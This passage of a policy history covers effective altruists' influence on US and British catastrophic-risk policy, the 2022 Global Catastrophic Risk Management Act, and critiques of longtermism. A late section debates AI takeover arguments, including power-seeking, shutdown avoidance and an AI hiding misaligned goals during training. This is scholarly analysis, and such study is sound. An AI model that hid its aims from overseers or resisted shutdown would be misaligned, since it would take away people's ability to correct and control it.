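Effective altruists had been encouraging one another to work in government well before FTX existed. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, recommended policy jobs to people worried about AI and pandemics. Members of the EA Forum compared graduate courses, posted vacancies and described working in Washington. A student who joined a university group because of global poverty could learn within a few months which fellowships led to a job in a Senate office.

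The movement's institutions were more cautious about elections. The Centre for Effective Altruism did not allow the student organisers it funded to take part in political activity, so Guarding Against Pandemics ended its appeal with guidance for them. They could not encourage members to donate as part of their work, but they could share the post, hold a discussion about whether lobbying was effective and use the group as a case study. They could also donate privately.

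In 2021, Open Philanthropy started a technology policy fellowship, mainly in AI and biotechnology, for people who wanted a policy job but lacked experience. It chose and trained the fellows and helped them find a host at a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. The host decided whether to accept a fellow. Placements usually lasted a year and could be renewed, and the host did not have to pay the fellow's salary.

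The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, expanded this model. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, less than a third of what Protect Our Future spent on Flynn. The institute received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's sole purpose was to prepare people for government, which had been one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET. Its co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had sat on its advisory board.

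Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Examiner's count. Others have gone to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit keep paying someone it lends to a federal agency. Many fellows receive job offers when their placements end, so a year funded by a donor can lead to a government career.

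A fellow in a congressional office does much of what a junior policy adviser does. House ethics guidance bars offices from giving an outside-funded fellow duties that benefit the sponsor beyond what the fellow learns. A House office may employ only 18 permanent staff, many of whom deal with voters' problems or the press. An adviser who handles technology may also cover farming and transport, so a fellow who has studied AI for years may be the only person in the office able to judge a technical claim. This gives the fellow some influence over which options reach the member, though no authority to choose between them.

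Horizon says it does not promote particular policies or select fellows for their ideology, and that each fellow's host decides what they work on. Someone close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticism of predictions that AI will cause an apocalypse. A critic at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees a conflict of interest in letting donors pay people who work on policies that concern those donors.

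The fellows' effects on policy are harder to trace than their placements. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls", and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security who studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both worked on a subject that mattered to the institute's funder, but neither profile identifies a decision the fellow changed. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

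Horizon was too new in 2022 for its fellows to have shaped the October export controls. Some of Open Philanthropy's earlier fellows could have been working in Congress that year, but nothing on record connects them to the catastrophic-risk law that passed in December.

### A bill on global catastrophic risk

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and Portman was its senior Republican, so the bill had a good chance of a hearing there. John Cornyn, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, joined them as sponsors in August. Representatives Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Dina Titus, a Democrat, sponsored a House version, H.R. 8574.

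The senators wanted the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. With its help, he would report to Congress on the dangers, check whether the government could keep functioning in a disaster, and plan how to look after civilians. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both this original text and the Senate committee's replacement for it.

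In a summer 2022 opinion article, *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Mike Rogers, a Republican, argued for a single assessment of catastrophic risks. The health department already prepared for pandemics, NASA tracked asteroids and the State Department worked on weapons of mass destruction, but Carson and Rogers complained that nobody had assessed all the threats together or planned for them as a group. Britain, by contrast, had a central ranking of its risks.

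The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August, after adopting a new version from Portman and Alex Padilla, a Democrat. Federal agencies had given technical help with the drafting, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The new version strengthened the bill in some ways, making the assessment a recurring duty and adding the military's most senior officer to the proposed interagency committee. It also replaced the separate national strategy for civilians with additions to existing emergency plans, which would be easier for officials to use.

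The final text was much weaker, especially in who had to do the work.

| Provision | Bill as introduced | Senate committee's version | Law of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | President, with a new interagency committee | President, with a larger interagency committee | Homeland security secretary and the head of the emergency agency, with no new committee |
| Assessment of risk | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
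| Forecast of rising or falling risk | Next 30 years | Next 30 years | Next ten years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on keeping government running | Yes | Yes, in more detail | No |
| Plans for civilians | Separate strategy and implementation plan | Annexes to existing federal plans | Annexes to existing federal plans |
| Unclassified version of the assessment | Required | Required | Not specified |

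The law requires the homeland security secretary and the administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate with representatives of 16 named groups of officials. It gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The interagency committee originally proposed, with a co-chair from the White House, could have pressed other departments to cooperate. It would also have included the director of national intelligence, who is not among the officials named in the law. Congress did not create a post like the Chief Risk Officer that Ord had proposed for Britain.

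### What the law covers

The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition of existential risk is narrower than the one many longtermists use, because it leaves out a permanent collapse or a lasting global tyranny that some people survive. The assessment could still cover such a disaster as a global catastrophic risk, but officials did not have to consider what humanity might lose over the following million years.

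Lawmakers also broadened the range of threats covered. The Senate committee's definition included only dangers that could cause extinction or seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide. The final definition also covers threats that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the failure is not global. A cyber-attack that shut down the American electricity grid for months might qualify. The broader definition suits a department that deals with domestic emergencies, but it could draw attention away from the rarer disasters that prompted the bill.

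Among the law's examples are nuclear war, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, severe pandemics and abrupt climate change. The list also covers threats from emerging technologies, whether people cause them deliberately or by accident. The definition does not name AI.

The assessment must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for the likelihood of the events and the harm they would do. Experts must also examine the most worrying threats individually, where credible estimates are possible. The U.S. Code also requires a full list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and an explanation of what prevents officials from measuring them better.

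Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century illustrates the kind of figure Congress was asking for. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance within 30 years would be about 1 in 19. The comparable figure under the law's definition would be lower, because his estimate covers more than extinction. His estimate also rests on his own judgement. Congress required officials to describe the uncertainty as well as produce a number, but ordering them to produce one could not improve the evidence.

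In the plans for civilians, officials must assume an extreme emergency in which several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments can barely operate and the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must test the plans in an exercise within a year of adding them to the existing federal ones, and the homeland security secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no deadline for adding the plans, so officials could delay every later step by postponing that one. Congress did set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the assessment, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) produced at RAND for the department.

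### How the text passed although the bill died

On 11 October 2022 the leaders of the homeland security committee proposed an amendment that would add the Act, along with other homeland security measures, to the annual defence bill. The Act comes first in the package as printed in the Congressional Record (2022).

Negotiators from the two chambers included the weaker version in the final defence bill, H.R. 7776. The House passed the bill on 8 December and the Senate a week later, and Biden signed it on 23 December. On 13 December, between the two votes, Peters formally reported S. 4488 to the full Senate. By then Congress no longer needed S. 4488, which still included the interagency committee that negotiators had removed from their version. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* records no later action on S. 4488, and LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management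 Act of 2022* lists it as "died in chamber".

Because the Act passed as part of the defence bill, it is hard to judge how much support it had. Members of Congress were voting at the same time on soldiers' pay, weapons and hundreds of other provisions, and many probably did not know that the bill contained a section on human extinction. It helped that the Act cost little. The Congressional Budget Office expected no direct spending and did not estimate the cost of carrying it out, and the law sets aside no money for the assessment or the plans. Guarding Against Pandemics had been asking for billions of dollars that other Democrats wanted for their own programmes, whereas Portman and Peters were asking for reports, plans and an exercise, so no organised group had a strong reason to oppose them.

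### Who proposed the Act

There is no public evidence of who first proposed the Act or whether anyone outside government helped to write it. The only drafting help on record came from federal agencies, on the committee's revisions. To justify the bill, the committee's report cites the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies catastrophic risks, and *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 report by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the director of national intelligence.

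After the bill was introduced, outside supporters urged Congress to pass it. They included Carson and Rogers and the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. Guarding Against Pandemics would have been an obvious ally, but the one lobbying engagement ProPublica lists for the group doesn't include S. 4488 among its bills. The group had used more than one lobbying firm, so it may still have helped.

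Effective altruists discussed the bill in *New US Senate Bill on X-Risk Mitigation*, an EA Forum thread. One reader asked what part people in their networks had played, and nobody in the thread answered. Another understood that the bill's drafters knew about the movement and could ask for help if they wanted it, and recommended against a coordinated public campaign. That account is second-hand and doesn't show that the drafters worked with the movement. Some readers had learned of the bill from a press release and could not at first find its text, which suggests that the wider community had not organised it, though a few people in Washington might have been involved without telling others.

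Readers also wondered which dangers from AI the senators had in mind. When Peters introduced the bill, he warned that people could abuse AI (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*). But one reader quoted a separate press release that mentioned "AI systems gone awry". The same phrase appears in the committee's announcement that it had approved the bill, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, in which Portman spoke of "runaway uses" of the technology. "Gone awry" could describe a misaligned system, and the law's reference to accidental threats would cover one. But neither senator explained the alignment problem, and "runaway uses" could equally mean reckless use by people.

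The bill's language suggests that whoever drafted it had read some of the research on existential risk. Few politicians would think to distinguish extinction from other global disasters or to ask for the cumulative risk over 30 years. The drafters could have found some of these ideas inside the government, since *Global Trends 2040* had already discussed runaway AI and engineered pandemics as existential risks. Portman was also interested in AI himself, having helped to found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and he was about to retire. The Act is reasonable evidence that ideas about existential risk had reached Congress. But without knowing who took them to Portman and Peters, nobody can credibly say how much credit any organisation that promoted them deserves, or how much difference it made.

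## Objections to the ideas and to the network, and the replies, 2021 to 2026

A year before Congress wrote existential risk into law, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER published a long attack on how their colleagues studied it. Both worked at British centres that had promoted the subject. They considered research on extinction valuable and overdue, but distrusted the moral assumptions behind much of it. Later critics were more concerned with the network's money, its effect on how much attention AI's present harms received, and the quality of its arguments about AI.

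### A moral view that few people share

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp called the dominant way of thinking in their field the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of wellbeing, so they prefer a larger happy population to a smaller one. Transhumanists see value in using technology to change human nature, for example by achieving immortality or far greater intelligence.

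These beliefs lead to an unusual definition of disaster. For Bostrom, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest physically feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp imagined people who live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Bostrom's definition classes that future with extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp suspected that many people would disagree.

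Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unpopular was thin. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who replied were men. Neither survey measured what the public wants from the far future. They admitted that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and called for much more research on public opinion.

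Their argument about power was stronger. They borrowed a definition from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who calls a group an elite if it makes decisions for a population and would be unlikely to result from a random draw of that population. By that standard they found the field "decidedly elitist". By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. It had given more than $14 million to Cremer's own institute.

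Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which future would be best. They also wanted members of the public to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations and have a say in them.

Governments had adopted little of the techno-utopian approach. The American law of 2022 defines existential risk as human extinction, so it would not cover a future in which people lived modestly for a billion years, and *Future Proof* justified its proposed spending by the cost of Covid-19. The criticism applies better to how advocates set their priorities. More than half of the project money in Ord's plan for Britain was for AI, which he judged the largest existential risk, and no public body had taken part in that judgement.

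### The cost-benefit reply

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley concede to such critics that many people do not think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. But they argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future people do not matter at all.

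Shulman and Thornley rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge safety rules. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley used the lowest figure.

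"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, it uses Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five of every nine people, so an average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

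Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. The itemised costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

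| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | About 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it came after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.97 | $646 billion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | About $1.60 |

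Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the package would pay for itself even if benefits to everyone else were ignored. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the Transportation Department's main figure, and a 3% discount rate, each dollar spent would return more than $20.

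The 17% risk does not appear in the table. The result depends on the 0.1-point reduction, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious assumptions, the package's costs would exceed its benefits if the true figure were below about one in 1,600.

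A shorter calculation in a footnote is stronger, because officials can check it against past disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. Cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

### Why the longtermist argument "overshoots"

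Shulman and Thornley also think that governments could not safely use the best-known longtermist argument, because it would justify far too much. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of future people is 100 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million of them in expectation. At $7 million each, they would be worth $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

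A government that accepted this arithmetic could demand almost any sacrifice. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose inhabitants would never rejoin the rest of the world. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it.

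They think longtermists would lose little by asking for less, since the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure achieves less than the one before. For example, if engineered diseases carry a 1% risk of existential catastrophe and two separate programmes would each halve it, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

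Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund these only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion. They also ask longtermists to observe the same limit when lobbying in private, partly out of respect for other citizens' preferences. This partly meets Cremer and Kemp's demand for democratic control, although economists would infer citizens' preferences instead of inviting citizens to deliberate.

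The two papers draw different lessons from the same survey. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people whether human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. At first, 23% thought so. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future lives would be much better than ours. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermists could win many people over. Cremer and Kemp stress how much the answers depend on the framing. Because the answers changed so much with the wording, the survey is weak evidence that the public either supports or rejects longtermism.

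Toby Ord, who commented on a draft, agreed that advocates should often start with the interests of people now alive. But he doubted that those interests would justify such a large package, particularly outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and he thought its government valued a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. That would make the benefits to Britain about one twenty-fifth as large, or around $26 billion on the cautious assumptions, for a $400 billion package. He also said officials should test each part separately, because a package whose average return is only slightly above its cost can include parts that lose money.

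Thornley replied that more realistic assumptions would justify most of the package and that countries could share the cost. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach. His objection does not undermine British advocates' request, since *Future Proof* called for about £50 million a year.

Ord also disagreed that longtermist arguments overshoot. He argued that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. He thought politicians were entitled to act on moral grounds before most voters agreed with them, as some did in ending slavery. An extreme policy might be impossible to carry out, but he saw nothing undemocratic in arguing on behalf of future people. Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but worried that those arguments give officials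 no way to decide how much safety a billion dollars should buy.

Ord thought cost-benefit analysis was a weak way to persuade politicians because it bores many of them and repels others. Democrats dropped Biden's $30 billion request for pandemic preparedness despite a strong economic case, which supports Ord's view.

Cost-benefit analysis answers the objection that catastrophe policy depends on a moral theory few people hold, but it only partly addresses the concern that a small circle of people estimates the risks. Shulman and Thornley cite forecasting websites and a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity. However, they start their own calculation with Ord's estimates.

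### Donors, fellows and AI companies

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the field's funding to a much larger audience. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

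Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's investigation for Fortune, called the influence covert. That is only partly fair, because Politico found several of the placements on Horizon's public website. It would have been harder to tell from the website how closely the fellows' backer was connected to AI companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

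Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

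Critics argued that these interests could affect the advice Congress received. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to protect the few companies able to meet its requirements, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May added $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants. In September he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body connected with Anthropic's governance.

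RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted to keep the document private because it was unfinished. It denied that any funder could influence its conclusions, and said it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, denied selecting fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks, but did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

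An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates Zwetsloot's answer. Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but that it also valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. A donor that advertises to people who already share its interests can shape a group of fellows without testing their beliefs.

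Michael Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees. He argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden large companies and spare small ones. Other experts disputed this because large companies can more easily afford to comply. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy, which would remove his personal gain, but his causes would still benefit if the company prospered. Not all the companies wanted licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

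Politico showed that the network had unusual access to Congress, but it had less evidence of influence. Two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior staff, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The best evidence that anyone had changed a politician's mind came from a public hearing, where Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott testified as a RAND expert, and his main example was the use of AI to create biological threats.

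### The same questions in London

British critics asked who was advising Rishi Sunak, whose government had become much more interested in extreme AI risks during 2023. Three of the four organisations that joined its new AI taskforce that September had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. Ian Hogarth, the chair, had invested in Anthropic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging for its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to work one day a week in the technology department. It had also presented Downing Street with a paper on regulating advanced models, whose co-authors included researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

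Luke Kemp had told colleagues that he had reservations about sending their staff into government, because he thought such close ties would make them lose their reputation for objectivity. Whittlestone shared the concern about companies dominating the debate and wanted more independent experts involved. The government denied that effective altruism was driving its policy and pointed to its wide consultation on AI regulation. The taskforce's advisers also included national-security officials and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

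Haydn Belfield thought, more modestly, that the world had become more dangerous. Existential-risk groups had been lobbying ministers for years, and he was not sure they had become better at it. His explanation fits the government's slow follow-up to its 2021 promise about non-aligned AGI.

### Attacks from the right

Conservative and libertarian writers soon adopted the story. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's findings as an account of a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation's work. In Britain, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It blamed a group of beliefs called TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements. The magazine, which is hostile to Westminster's elites, had borrowed the term from two prominent critics of existential-risk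 advocacy, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who is well known for her work on AI's present harms.

By 2025 the right had shifted its attention from licences to export controls on chips. The Washington Examiner connected Horizon's fellows with these controls, which effective altruists and national-security hawks both tend to support. Supporters argued that the controls would also leave more chips for American companies, but Altman and others replied that American firms did not lack high-end chips. This disagreement weakens the theory that the network simply promotes what AI companies want, although Anthropic and OpenAI may want different things.

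The partisan labels fit badly, since Horizon had placed more fellows with Republican offices in Congress than with Democratic ones, and the socialist magazine Jacobin had attacked longtermists for encouraging a cold war with China. These critics disagreed about what the network wanted, but they all reasonably complained that a few donors could pay for so much of the expertise available to governments. Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them.

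### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Raji also objected that lawmakers would neglect what AI was already doing, such as reproducing bias, spreading misinformation and weakening privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest. If so, time spent on extinction would leave less of Congress's limited time for present harms. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, sets out to answer that editorial.

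Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. The two political scientists ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They recorded their plans before collecting the data, so they could not quietly change the test to suit the results. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

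People were much more worried about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from current problems.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about biased software. But the experiments asked members of the public how worried they were, and did not measure how officials, regulators or funders divide their limited time and money. A participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a Senate aide who spends a free week on licensing cannot also spend it on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction.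 It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at policy as well as public discussion and finds little support for the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. It reports that attention to immediate problems has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and has sometimes increased. That answers critics who expected present harms to disappear from the agenda, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Attention to present harms might have grown more, or less, without the discussion of existential risk.

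Before 2023, existential risk was too small a part of British AI policy to displace much else. The distraction argument is more plausible for later years, when governments assigned staff and money specifically to extreme risks from AI. Even then, a government can hire more people to work on both, as RAND's spokesman implied when he said analysts should consider catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects.

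### Whether the case for dangerous AI is strong enough

David Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, questions whether the danger is real. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines one of the main arguments that AI could end human control of the world. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, people will soon be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so, but making those agents safe will be harder than making them look safe. Some unsafe agents will seek power over people and eventually take all of it, permanently.

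The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals might all pursue power because, like money, it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this shows how far an agent will go to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To reach Carlsmith's conclusion, a defender must show that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this much stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

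Defenders of the argument usually point out how often AI systems learn the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that minor misalignment is not enough, since an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires systems that care very little about human disempowerment, or that want something else so much that they would accept it.

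He also thinks examples from simple systems are weak evidence about modern language models, which understand a great deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

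This need not reassure a defender. A system that knew what people wanted to hear would give the same answer whether or not it shared their values, and what a system says in conversation may not predict what it does when it can act over a long period. Shulman and Thornley argue that a capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well in training and hide its aims until people could no longer stop it. They add that companies and countries racing to build AGI may cut corners on testing. Thorstad concedes that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, but he wants evidence that they would become extreme enough to cause a catastrophe, and the possibility of deception is not evidence of that.

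Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, and show that, for most ways of assigning value to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more options open. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose later between two others. If we assign values to the three states at random, one of the two reached by staying on will be the best in two-thirds of cases, so the agent will usually stay on.

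Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of conquering humanity. He also argues that the counting method can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than staying in the world, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose it, and the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever agent would notice that all of Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Developers also do not choose an agent's values at random. Most people would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, and they do not become likely to prefer a crime just because there are many others they could commit.

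Defenders can accept these criticisms of the theorem and still think the risk deserves public money, because a government does not need proof of a danger before paying for protection. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance in their package. If Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is ten times too high, the true figure is 1% over a century, or about 0.1% in the next decade. Even then, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed about one sixty-fifth of the decade's risk. Thorstad could answer that without a sound argument there is no basis for the 1% either.

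Thorstad thinks policy has moved ahead of the philosophy. He cites Sunak's 2023 AI summit and a Californian safety bill, among other examples, and argues that such unusual concern needs correspondingly strong support. His criticism applies directly to measures meant to stop AI escaping human control, including the British promise about non-aligned AGI. It does not apply to the danger that people will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, which does not depend on AI seeking power. The strength of the argument also matters more for a licensing system than for a research grant. If the theory is mistaken, a grant would waste a limited sum, but licensing could keep useful technology from the public and protect the largest companies from competition.

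## Catastrophic-risk commitments after 2022: what was carried out

British ministers had made most of their promises about extreme risks by December 2022, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 inherited them. By late 2026 officials had improved how they assess these risks, but had done much less about who is responsible for them and how the Treasury decides what to spend on them. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security was ten months late in publishing the assessment that Congress had ordered, and there is no public sign of the plans that were supposed to follow.

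### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied on a 2011 strategy for influenza and had given too little thought to stopping a new disease from spreading. The MP Jim Shannon quoted her phrase "fatal strategic flaws" in a debate on resilience on 10 June 2026 (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th June 2026*, 2026).

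Hallett made ten recommendations. She wanted officials to assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case, to have red teams test their plans, and to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. She recommended that the Cabinet Office take over leading preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country from the department responsible for each risk. She also called for a new independent body, set up by law, to advise ministers and examine their preparations.

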